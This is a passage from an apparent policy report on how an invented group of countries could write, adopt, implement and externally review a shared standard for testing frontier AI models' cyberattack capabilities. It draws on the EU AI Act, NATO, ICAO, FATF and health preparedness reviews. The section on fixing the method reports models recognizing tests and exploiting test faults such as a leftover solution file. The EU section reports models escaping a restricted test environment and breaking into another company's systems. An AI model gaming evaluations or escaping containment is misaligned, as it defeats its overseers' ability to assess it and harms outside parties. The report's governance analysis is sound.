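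The ban has not produced quick commitments either. By 29 June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database had recorded 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The delay has several possible causes, and the federal clause is unlikely to be the main one.

Drafters have three other choices, which they can combine:

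| Rule | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow reservations only to listed clauses | Protects the core | Negotiators keep adding clauses to the list |
| Require reasons and an expiry date | Makes a country defend its exception again | Ministries renew exceptions without thought |
| Count only full commitments towards entry into force | Makes the headline number meaningful | A few reluctant countries can delay everyone |

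The invented countries could bar reservations to the paragraphs on attempts, scoring and reporting, but allow them to the paragraphs on the start date and the treatment of updates. Each reservation would need a reason and would lapse after two years. Under the Commission's guidelines, states should already give reasons as far as possible. Reasons would also help the drafters. If five countries enter reservations to the same paragraph because their laboratories can't afford to comply with it, the paragraph may be flawed.

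The rule for counting commitments can decide whether a standard enters into force. Suppose five of the twelve countries make full, dated commitments, four make dated commitments with reservations, and three give no date. With a threshold of eight, the standard enters into force if all positive answers count, as they do in NATO, but not if only the five full commitments count. It would probably be better than either to lower the threshold to five and require that both countries with frontier developers be among them. This would give each of those two countries a veto, but a standard without them would cover few of the important models when they are first released.

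### Fixing the duty and updating the method

Many evaluators would object that their science is too immature for binding rules, and they have good evidence. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Some models' outputs mention that they are being tested, but according to the Network's guidance, measuring recognition that does not appear in the output is still an open line of research. Models also exploit faults in tests, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Other tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. A government that wrote today's method into law could be running a useless test in three years, and the law would lend authority to the reassuring scores.

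The usual approach is to make the duty binding and put the method in a separate document that experts can update. NATO puts the duty in a covering agreement and the method in a technical standard, and the EU's AI Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. A test method written into the treaty itself could be very hard to update. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

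The reply is convincing for duties to test, keep logs, report uncertainty and share results. These duties don't require a perfect method, and the records would help researchers learn which methods work. The reply is less convincing for a binding release limit, because a score of 12 steps shouldn't determine whether a product goes on sale if experts doubt what the 12 means. Governments may still need to act on uncertain scores, as they do on uncertain medical evidence. They could require a developer to respond to a worrying result without basing the release decision on one number alone.

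A country that accepts a duty whose method can change is also making an open-ended commitment. If a technical committee raised the number of attempts from 20 to 200, the new tests could cost the country far more than those it agreed to. NATO guards against this by requiring countries to ratify again after major changes. A minor amendment turns Edition A, Version 1 into Edition A, Version 2, while a major revision produces Edition B. In both cases, the custodian must identify the changed parts.

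For an AI test, a change should count as major if it noticeably alters scores or costs. The committee could check this by running the old and new versions on the same few models. Correcting a spelling mistake in a form would be minor, but lengthening the attack from 20 steps to 30 would be major, because a score of 12 on the new version would not be comparable to a 12 on the old one.

Frequent major changes bring back the problem that a shared standard was supposed to solve. If the committee issued a new edition every six months and countries took up to 18 months to adopt each one, four editions could be in use at once, and few of the scores would be comparable.

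The twelve countries could issue at most one major edition of the test a year, with a common changeover date, like NATO's effective date, when the old edition would expire. Each report would name the edition used. For a few months, laboratories would run both editions on a reference model so that readers could relate old scores to new ones. A laboratory that thinks the current test has become too easy should be free to run a harder one as well, as long as it reports that score separately and still completes the agreed test.

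## Putting the standard into national law, budgets and laboratories

Once a government has signed a standard, it has to make the work somebody's job. For a test like the one in the invented clause, with its 20 scored attempts and 80 hours of preparation, it needs:

- a legal duty on developers to submit models, or a power to demand them;
- a named authority that holds the power;
- access to the version that the developer intends to release, with safeguards off;
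- people who can attack computers and write a fair report about it;
- computing time and a closed network;
- money for more than the first year;
- a route from a bad result to a decision, including who may delay a release and how fast.

If one item is missing, the others can be wasted. A laboratory without access to models before their release can test only those already on sale, and a laboratory whose findings don't feed into any decision may find something alarming that nobody has the power to act on.

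### What 27 governments did with a deadline

The European Union's AI Act provides the best record of governments putting such things in place, because all 27 member states had to name the same two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale.

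Most governments were late. The survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the deadline, 21 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. In the newest full count, updated on 17 June 2026 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, nine states had designated both authorities, 12 had designated only one or had published a bill or an announcement, and the other six had done none of these.

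At most six of those nine met the deadline, because the Finnish, Italian and Slovenian laws took effect after it. Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland and Lithuania are the most likely to have met it, since Hungary and Malta had announced nothing a week before. Germany's law came into force on 29 July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and probably raised the total to ten.

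Even these small numbers are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark because a law named the country's digital agency on the day of the deadline. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article from a year later, reports that the country still had no national supervisor. The law may not cover all the duties that began to apply in August 2026.

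The Commission's list of national contact points covered seven states in September 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, and eight in March 2026, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament research note. Only five of the eight are among the Institute's nine. The other three, Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, had given the Commission a contact point without completing both designations. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta are among the nine but were missing from the list.

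According to the survey, the delays were mostly due to politics. French agencies reportedly could not agree on who should get which powers, and Germany held an early election. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, but it had not become law 18 months later. Lending engineers to these three countries would not have helped.

All 27 states named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, which was easier because governments only had to identify bodies that already did such work. Twelve countries in a hurry should probably also give their test to an existing agency, though that would not provide the agency with more hackers.

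Naming an authority can also make a country look readier than it is. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities and announced in September 2025 that it was among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act. The national office that was to coordinate those authorities was not due until August 2026. In Austria, the Green party, Grüne (2026), complained on 30 July 2026 that the government had still named no authority. Yet *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a map of 72 bodies in 30 countries, lists Austria's AI service desk as the country's central authority. The desk advises companies, but in June the government had not yet given it the powers of a market surveillance authority.

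### Who tests frontier models in the EU

These delays matter less for frontier models because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Member states enforce the rules on most other AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also supervised systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A cyberattack test of a frontier model would fall to the AI Office, even in a country that has not named an authority.

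The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

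The powers also have a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found that the law was unclear on the breach because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The invented clause has a similar weakness. It requires a test before release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before any government looked at it.

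By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. Three advocacy groups, along with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission followed up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Asking for this information is a reasonable start, but the Commission will need more testers to check the answers.

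### When the law has to wait for the standard

European standards bodies write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

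This gives companies a strong reason to use the standard without forcing them to. It also lets a slow committee hold up the law. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, and companies faced legal duties without the documents meant to explain them.

The EU responded by postponing the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for systems built into products was extended by a year, to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the wish to have standards and guidance ready first as one of the reasons. Worries about competitiveness also slowed the Act, so the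 committees were only partly responsible for the delay.

The Omnibus made other changes, including new prohibited practices and a larger role for the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. These developers can rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist, which is one reason enforcement could start on time.

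The twelve invented countries could copy that arrangement. Their laws could name a simpler existing test that applies from the start date if the common test isn't ready by then. Developers who disliked the simpler test would then have a reason to help the committee finish the common one.

If a standard only requires a developer to have a written testing procedure, the developer can gain a presumption of conformity without running any tests. An inspector who finds the procedure on file then needs evidence of nonconformity before acting. For a cyberattack test, the presumption should apply only if the developer has completed the test and has the logs.

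### Four routes into domestic law

A country can give force to a shared standard through legislation that refers to it, licensing, government purchasing or agreements with developers. The times below are rough estimates.

| Route | Time to install | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation that refers to the standard | One to three years | The law cites an edition that laboratories no longer use |
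| Licensing | Two years or more | An overworked office approves every model just before the deadline |
| Public procurement | Three to twelve months | Buyers accept a certificate without reading the report |
| Voluntary agreement | A few weeks to a year | The developer grants access too late, or to an older version |

**Legislation** binds every developer that sells in the country, including those that wouldn't adopt the standard voluntarily. Its drafters must decide how to cite the standard. If the law cites edition 1, parliament must act again before edition 2 can apply. If it cites "the current edition", an international committee can change national law without a vote in parliament, which some constitutions may not allow. Letting a minister adopt each new edition by order is a workable compromise if the minister has a deadline. Amending a law can be much quicker than making one. The Omnibus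 took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, though EU institutions may have hurried because the old deadline was approaching.

**Licensing** goes further because a developer may not release a model until the authority approves it. If the laboratory does nothing, the developer must wait, and its complaints will make ministers notice that the laboratory is short of staff. That pressure can be useful, but it can also lead to careless approvals. A rule that automatically approves a model if the authority has not responded within 30 days would remove the pressure and most of the protection that licensing provides.

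The United States has not chosen either route at the federal level. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Even if Congress passed one of these bills in 2027, a working test could still be a year or two away.

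**Procurement** usually needs no new law, because a government may decide what it buys. NATO's procurement agency, for example, buys only qualified designs of standard rifle ammunition. A tax office could likewise refuse any model without a complete report from the common test. This rule would affect only developers that want government business. It also helps if the contract applies the condition to updates, because an update could otherwise replace the tested model with an untested one within months.

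**Voluntary agreements** are quickest. The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, less than a year after the government announced the institute. Such agreements let testers learn the work while parliament debates legislation. But a developer can stop cooperating when a result would embarrass it, which is when the public most needs the test.

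Most of the twelve countries would do well to start with agreements and procurement, and to introduce a bill in parliament the same year. Each agreement should have an expiry date, because a government that is comfortable with its agreement may otherwise decide it no longer needs the law.

### Powers and resources of the testing bodies

The bodies that would run a common test differ in what they may demand and what they can afford. The budgets below show their initial government funding, so they are a poor guide to current spending.

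| Body | Power over developers | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can require documents and access, and the Commission can fine | About 40 people in its AI safety unit in autumn 2026 |
| UK AISI | Founded without power to compel access; relies on agreements | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards; relies on agreements | Up to $10 million in federal funds for 2024 |
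| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Founded without power to compel access | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |

Britain gave AISI money and specialists but no legal power to compel developers. Its experience suggests that a body can still do a great deal of testing as long as developers want to cooperate. The EU gave its AI Office legal powers but rather few specialists. The office has held those powers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how much 40 people can do with them.

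Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, which could support a respectable team but probably not a full test of every frontier model. Cooperation makes the money go further. Under their October 2026 partnership, Britain and Canada will explore staff exchanges, and the Cabinet Office says they will use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reporting. Those channels may prove more valuable than the exchanges, because a visiting engineer is of limited use if secrecy rules prevent access to the logs.

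### When to share a laboratory

Much of the cost of a testing laboratory is the same whether it tests one model or ten. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff and equipment cost €6 million a year and each test costs another €200,000. Testing nine models then costs €7.8 million. Three countries that each tested all nine in their own laboratories would pay €7.8 million each, but if they shared one laboratory they would pay €2.6 million each. They would also need to recruit only a third as many engineers in total, which may matter more than the money.

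When countries share a laboratory, its mistakes affect all of them. Some mistakes are due to chance. For example, 20 attempts have a 12% chance of missing a model with a one-in-ten success rate. If two laboratories each make 20 attempts, the chance that both miss it falls to about 1.5%, but a shared laboratory could get the same protection by making 40 attempts itself. Other mistakes come from judgement, such as a poor choice of prompts, and more attempts by the same team won't correct them. The twelve countries therefore need several independent laboratories, but far fewer than twelve.

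A country should normally run its own laboratory if it is home to a frontier developer or wants to test models against secret government systems. But a developer's home country has a reason to be lenient, so its scores should not be the only ones for that developer's models. Countries that each have some money and a few specialists are well suited to sharing a laboratory. In the invented group, the two countries that can pay for a laboratory but can't staff one could fund posts at a neighbour's instead.

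The three countries that never planned to test can rely on another laboratory's reports if they trust how it works, and so do without a test network and most of the staff. They still need a law, an authority and at least one person who can read a log and notice that the laboratory made only six attempts. They also need their own procedure for deciding what to do with a score, because a foreign laboratory cannot stop a release in their market. The EU has gone furthest in pooling this work, with one office for 27 states and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts whom national authorities can ask for help.

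### The first year

The hypothetical countries gave themselves two years to prepare. A government that waits until the second year to start will probably find that the engineers have taken other jobs and the budget is closed to new requests. The checklist below covers the first twelve months after signing. An item is complete only when the country can produce the evidence listed in the last column.

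| By month | Task | Evidence that closes it |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Name the authority | A published order, and a contact person who answers another country's question within five working days |
| 2 | Choose an own, shared or foreign laboratory | A notice to the other eleven countries and the laboratory's written consent |
| 4 | Arrange interim access | Signed agreements with developers that cover unreleased versions with safeguards off |
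| 6 | Fund the work | A line in the adopted budget for at least two years, and a record of the first payment |
| 6 | Start the legislation | A bill before parliament that contains the duty to submit models and the power to delay a release |
| 8 | Hire the testers | Contracts with start dates, and a practice report that the new staff wrote themselves |
| 9 | Build the test network | Complete logs of 20 attempts by a model that anyone can download |
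| 10 | Try out the access | Logs from one model that its developer has not yet released |
| 11 | Rehearse a bad result | Dated minutes in which officials receive an invented high score and decide within five working days |
| 12 | Exchange a report | A full report on the common form, with receipts from the other eleven countries |

A country that relies on another laboratory can replace the tasks for months 8, 9 and 10 with a single review, in which its official checks that laboratory's practice logs and sends back written questions. Other countries should be slightly suspicious of a review that raises no questions.

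A government can complete the first two items in an afternoon, and it will be tempted to announce that it is on schedule. The rehearsal in month 11 costs almost nothing, yet governments may well resist it more than the expensive items. The economy and security ministries have to settle, before a real company is involved, which of them may hold back a model. If they can't agree, the country has the same problem that reportedly delayed France, but still has a year to solve it.

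## Reviewing national systems from outside

A government can complete the first-year checklist without anyone else examining the evidence. In an outside review, other countries or an international body examine what the government has done. Aviation, finance and health all have such reviews, and their records show what reviewers tend to notice and miss.

The table compares outside methods with self-report, in which a country describes its own progress.

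| Method | Cost | Intrusion | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A few days of officials' time | None | Whatever officials don't know or would rather not say |
| Document review | A few weeks for a small team | Low | Whether anybody follows the documents |
| Site visit | A team for a week or two, plus preparation | High but brief | Bad habits that staff drop while the visitors are there |
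| Continuous monitoring | Permanent staff and a database | Moderate but constant | Changes that nobody enters in the database |

The cheaper methods are useful mainly for deciding which countries to send reviewers to. Reviewers can read a country's laws remotely, but they have to talk to its inspectors to learn whether inspections take place.

### One score from 790 questions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has audited how well governments oversee aviation safety since 1999. Its auditors work from a fixed list of protocol questions. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They cover eight areas: legislation, the aviation authority's organization, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation,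 and aerodromes.

Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is

score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country scores 70% if auditors mark 490 of its 700 applicable questions satisfactory. Questions about aircraft manufacture don't lower the score of a country that builds no aircraft. The country has to prove its compliance, because auditors record a deficiency whenever they can't get enough evidence of it.

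ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average reached 69% in 2025. At the end of 2024, the averages for the eight areas ranged from 56.1% for accident investigation to 82.5% for airworthiness. Individual states can score much higher. Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* puts Oman's score at 95.95%, up from 60.47% in 2020.

ICAO also groups the questions by what the state has to do, from passing a law to fixing the problems its inspectors find. The averages for each group at the end of 2024 are more informative than the overall score.

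| Region | Aviation law | Surveillance | Resolving safety problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 78.3% | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |

The last two regions score nearly the same on aviation laws, but one scores about twice as high as the other on resolving safety problems. A reviewer who read only the laws would miss this difference. A single overall score also hides it, because a missing paragraph in a regulation counts as much as a missing inspection. ICAO therefore calculates separate scores for the practical elements and for the questions that matter most to safety.

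It is less clear whether the scores track accidents. ICAO compares the decline in fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to later traffic. It attributes the improvement partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Comparing individual states' scores with their accident records would be a better test, but ICAO's analysis of the programme's impact doesn't include one.

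Across regions, low audit scores roughly match high accident rates. Africa had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights, according to Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025*, and ICAO's two sub-Saharan regions had the lowest surveillance scores at the end of 2024. But the African rate is based on seven accidents, and poorer countries may have worse runways as well as fewer inspectors. Worldwide accident figures vary too much from year to year to show a link, while the average audit score has hardly changed. ICAO (2025) reported that accidents rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. They fell to 85 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 that year because a single accident killed 260 people.

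There is better evidence that the auditors do not approve countries automatically. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that audits help, though some governments may just have learned what auditors ask. Large gains may also reflect the type of mission. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Missions of that type verify that a state has corrected earlier faults, so they are much more likely to find improvement than decline.

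ICAO calls its system continuous monitoring, and states update an online database between visits, but the visits can be far apart. The Express Tribune described a two-week audit of the United States, by 12 auditors from 10 countries, as the first since 2007. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), ICAO carried out only 20 activities in 2025, seven were postponed, and it identified nearly three new findings for each one it closed. The head of the programme wants to explore time limits on old results. AI reviews would need such a limit, because a laboratory's old score is a poor guide to its current state once its best engineers have left.

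### Rating the law and the results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It and nine regional bodies cover 205 jurisdictions, and members review one another. FATF reviewers give two sets of ratings, and reviewers of national AI safety systems should probably do the same.

The first set of ratings covers technical compliance, meaning whether a country has the required laws and institutions. Reviewers rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of 40 recommendations. The second set covers effectiveness. MemberCheck's *FATF Mutual Evaluations* lists 11 outcomes, such as understanding the risks and cooperating with other countries, which reviewers rate high, substantial, moderate or low. A country might get a good technical rating for requiring companies to name their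 real owners, but a low effectiveness rating because the police can't get accurate names when they need them.

That example is realistic. In FATF's 2022 stocktaking, about 52% of countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9% met the effectiveness requirements, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. Across all the recommendations, 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek put effectiveness at 21%.

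Newer figures suggest that the gap persists, although they measure it differently. Technical compliance now exceeds 75% in all of FATF's major areas, according to NGM's summary of FATF's latest annual report. In 2025 FATF found major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing in 69% of the jurisdictions it had assessed, as Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reported.

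Some of the gap between laws and results is a matter of time, since a country has to pass a law before it can convict anybody under it, and a complicated case may take years. The two scales also have different thresholds, so subtracting 21 from 76 doesn't give the percentage of countries that pass laws without intending to enforce them. But most countries still had poor results after a decade in which legal compliance rose 40 points, and a reviewer who rated only laws would have reported the rise and missed the poor results.

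FATF has responded by giving results more weight in the round of reviews whose first reports it adopted in October 2025. It gives countries with weaknesses a list of actions to complete within three years. It also visits some countries to see whether reforms last. In June 2026 it decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its action plan and that a team should visit to verify that reforms had begun and were continuing.

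By contrast, the Basel Committee, which writes international rules for banks, mainly reviews countries by comparing their regulations with its own text, clause by clause. These reviews can embarrass powerful members. In 2014, the committee rated the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant. But banks can be unsafe even when national regulations match the committee's text. Much of the Indonesian rulebook that Walter studied would probably have passed such a review, because the problem was how banks counted bad loans.

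### When countries mark their own work

Health allows a more direct comparison, because many governments have scored themselves and let outsiders score them in the same year. The International Health Regulations require countries to maintain defences against the spread of disease, such as laboratories and early-warning systems. Every country must assess itself each year. It may also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, normally every four or five years, in which domestic and outside experts assess it together and publish a report.

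A self-assessment can be fairly serious. In Sierra Leone, officials from several sectors meet for two or three days, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score and then recommend one to the whole meeting. But the people who agree on the scores often run the services being scored.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of self-assessments and external evaluations from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. Its authors all work for the World Health Organization, which runs both systems. On a scale of 0 to 100, countries rated themselves an average of 13.2 points higher than external evaluators did. Each of the five capacity levels is worth 20 points, so the gap is about two-thirds of a level.

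The gap between self-assessed scores and outside reviewers' scores fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023, probably partly because definitions became clearer. The earliest self-assessments did not use the five levels, so the different scoring format may explain part of the original gap. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may count a capacity because it exists, while outside reviewers check whether it works. Scores differed most in the middle of the scale, where the descriptions are more open to interpretation.

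This is encouraging for anyone drafting a form. A government can less easily overrate itself when it must choose between "has a laboratory" and "has completed 20 attempts on each of its last three models". But close agreement doesn't prove either score is right, and countries that volunteer for an evaluation may be more candid than those that don't.

### What the health scores predicted

External evaluation scores were poor predictors of countries' COVID-19 deaths. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) studied 91 countries. After adjusting for wealth, age and other differences, it found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. But three months into the pandemic they had recorded more COVID-19 deaths, and by six months there was no significant relationship. *Evaluation of joint external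 evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in 96 countries, where higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia but had little predictive value for COVID-19.

Undercounting explains some of this. A well-prepared country tests more people, so it records more of its cases and deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that each five-point rise on the Global Health Security Index, a separate measure of preparedness, went with death records that were about 11% more complete.

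Under-reporting can't explain everything, though. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates corrected for under-reporting in 177 countries and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates tended to be lower where people had more trust in government or in each other.

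Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend preparedness scores. They cite an analysis by Ledesma and colleagues in which countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index had fewer excess deaths over two years. They also argue that the scores are meant to identify missing capacities, which a country needs for a good response, though having them doesn't guarantee one. A government can demand that its neighbour fill a gap such as a missing laboratory, though it can't demand that the neighbour elect better leaders.

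Their argument supports the reviews well but the total scores less well. A country with no laboratory can't test for a new virus, however well it is led. But officials and journalists will read a high total as a promise of safety, whatever its designers intended. Jain and colleagues note that the evaluations look mainly at whether policies and systems exist, which is easier to show than how well they would work at the speed a pandemic requires. Reviewers of AI testing should therefore watch a laboratory at work and not publish one combined score. Even a good review would give only modest assurance about a model that behaves unlike any the laboratory has tested.

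### Who reviews, and who can object

The three systems differ on points that can decide whether a review is worth having.

| | Aviation | Money laundering | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | States nominate auditors; ICAO selects and trains them | Assessors from other members; the International Monetary Fund leads some reviews | Domestic and outside experts |
| Publication | Scores for each state, by area | Reports and ratings | Reports |
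| Room for the state to resist | Can ask to postpone a visit | Members discuss and adopt the report | Can decline to be evaluated |
| Interval | No fixed interval; depends partly on risk | Six years in the new round | Four to five years |

Postponement can weaken a review system. According to ICAO, states had ten of its activities postponed between 2022 and 2024, a period with 97 activities in all. The health rule is the weakest of the three because reviews are voluntary, so the governments with the most to hide can avoid them. The twelve invented countries should make reviews compulsory when they sign the standard, before anyone knows who will do badly.

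They also need to guard against political trading, in which one government judges another's laboratory leniently in return for the same favour or for a vote on something unrelated. FATF is exposed to this because its members adopt the reports on one another. Its quality and consistency review before publication is a useful safeguard, because people outside the original team can ask why one country got a better rating than another on similar facts.

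The twelve governments could go further by each nominating three qualified people, from whom a small permanent secretariat would draw the team by lot. The secretariat would exclude anyone from the country under review, from a country that the reviewed country is reviewing that year, or from a country with a competing developer. It would also pay the reviewers' costs. The reviewed government could correct factual errors within 15 working days and have its reply printed in the report, but no government could vote on the findings.

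The whole team should sign every finding, because drawing lots won't protect a reviewer whose government depends on the reviewed country for energy or weapons. Drawing lots also won't overcome reviewers' reluctance to cause trouble, which Walter suspected at the international institutions that reviewed banks after the Asian crisis. Publishing the findings helps with that reluctance, since outsiders can compare them with what they know.

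### A review of one invented country

In the example of the invented country that exempts its own developer from the cyberattack test, the government has reported that it adopted the standard. The secretariat sends four reviewers, who spend two weeks on documents, one week in the country and one week writing.

**Documents.** Six weeks before the visit, the reviewers ask for:

- the law or order that requires tests, with every exemption;
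- a list of all frontier models that developers released in the country since the last review;
- the laboratory's register of tests;
- the laboratory's budget, its actual spending and its staff list with start and leaving dates;
- its agreements with developers on access;
- the reports it sent to the other countries, and any decision that followed.

The reviewers check the list of releases against the developers' own announcements, then compare it with the register. In this case, developers released nine models and the laboratory tested seven. Both untested models came from the home developer. The comparison takes an afternoon, and it would have exposed the exemption even if the government had left it out of the documents.

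The reviewers interview the laboratory's director and, without the director present, two engineers who ran tests. They ask the engineers what they would have done with another week, because people are often more willing to describe a shortage than a failure. They also interview the official who can delay a release, the budget officer, staff at two developers, and someone who recently left the laboratory. They ask everyone what happened after the last worrying score.

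On the first morning, the reviewers draw three of the seven past tests by lot. The laboratory has until evening to produce the complete files, including raw logs, settings and staff hours. The reviewers count the attempts and recalculate the scores from the logs.

If two of the seven tests were careless, a random draw of three would have about a 71% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5). The chance would be 43% with one careless test and 89% with three. If the laboratory chose the files, the chance could be close to zero.

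These figures also help determine how often reviewers should visit. In the earlier invented model, a country stopped pretending once its chance of detection exceeded 30%. Suppose that threshold applies to each year, that reviewers recognize every careless file they draw, and that they look only at the latest year's tests. A 71% chance of detection per visit then averages about 36% a year if reviewers visit every two years, which is above the threshold, but only 24% if they visit every three. A government could behave well only in the years it expected a visit, so reviewers should draw from all the tests since the last review.

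The reviewers also observe one evaluation. They bring a model that anyone can download, and the laboratory runs the full test on it. They watch the preparation and the first attempts, and receive the remaining logs later if the test outlasts the visit. Staff will take more care than usual while being watched, so the reviewers compare the observed work with the three files. If the engineers try 40 settings in front of visitors but the old files show only six, that suggests the earlier tests were less thorough.

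The published findings rate law and practice separately, as FATF does. These are some of the invented results.

| Requirement | In law | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every frontier model before release | Partly; an order allows exemptions | No | Seven of nine models tested; both gaps are from the home developer |
| Make 20 scored attempts | Yes | Partly | Two files show 20 attempts and one shows 12 |
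| Test with cyber safeguards off | Yes | Not verified | The ministry withheld one developer's access agreement |
| Report within ten working days | Yes | Yes | Receipts from other countries match all three files |
| Send worrying scores to someone who can delay a release | No | No | Officials named two different ministries |

If each review takes four people four weeks, reviewing all twelve countries every two years takes 96 person-weeks a year, or roughly two full-time posts. The cost is modest, but finding reviewers who can read the logs and whose laboratories can spare them would be harder.

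The same team should visit the laboratories that other countries rely on. A country without a laboratory still needs its own shorter review, covering its law, its one or two trained officials and what they did with the scores they received. Under a similar ICAO rule, a state may delegate safety work to a regional organization but stays responsible and must keep enough staff to deal with what that organization sends back.

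### Reviewing work that contains secrets

A government will object that foreign visitors could learn how to attack its networks or take a developer's secrets home. This objection is partly right, because the log of a successful cyberattack test shows how to carry out the attack, and an unreleased model may be worth billions.

But the reviewers don't need most of the secret material. To check whether a laboratory made 20 attempts and scored them correctly, they need the logs and the scoring rules, not the model's weights (the numbers in the trained model). They can read the logs under supervision on the laboratory's own machines, and take their notes away once the laboratory has checked them for attack details. The observed test doesn't involve a secret model.

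For the rest, the twelve countries could split each report into a public version and a confidential annex. The public version would contain the ratings, the number of tests and general reasons for each finding. The annex would go to named officials in the other eleven governments. Some of these governments may lack an agreement to exchange classified material with the reviewed country, and would have to reach one before the first visit.

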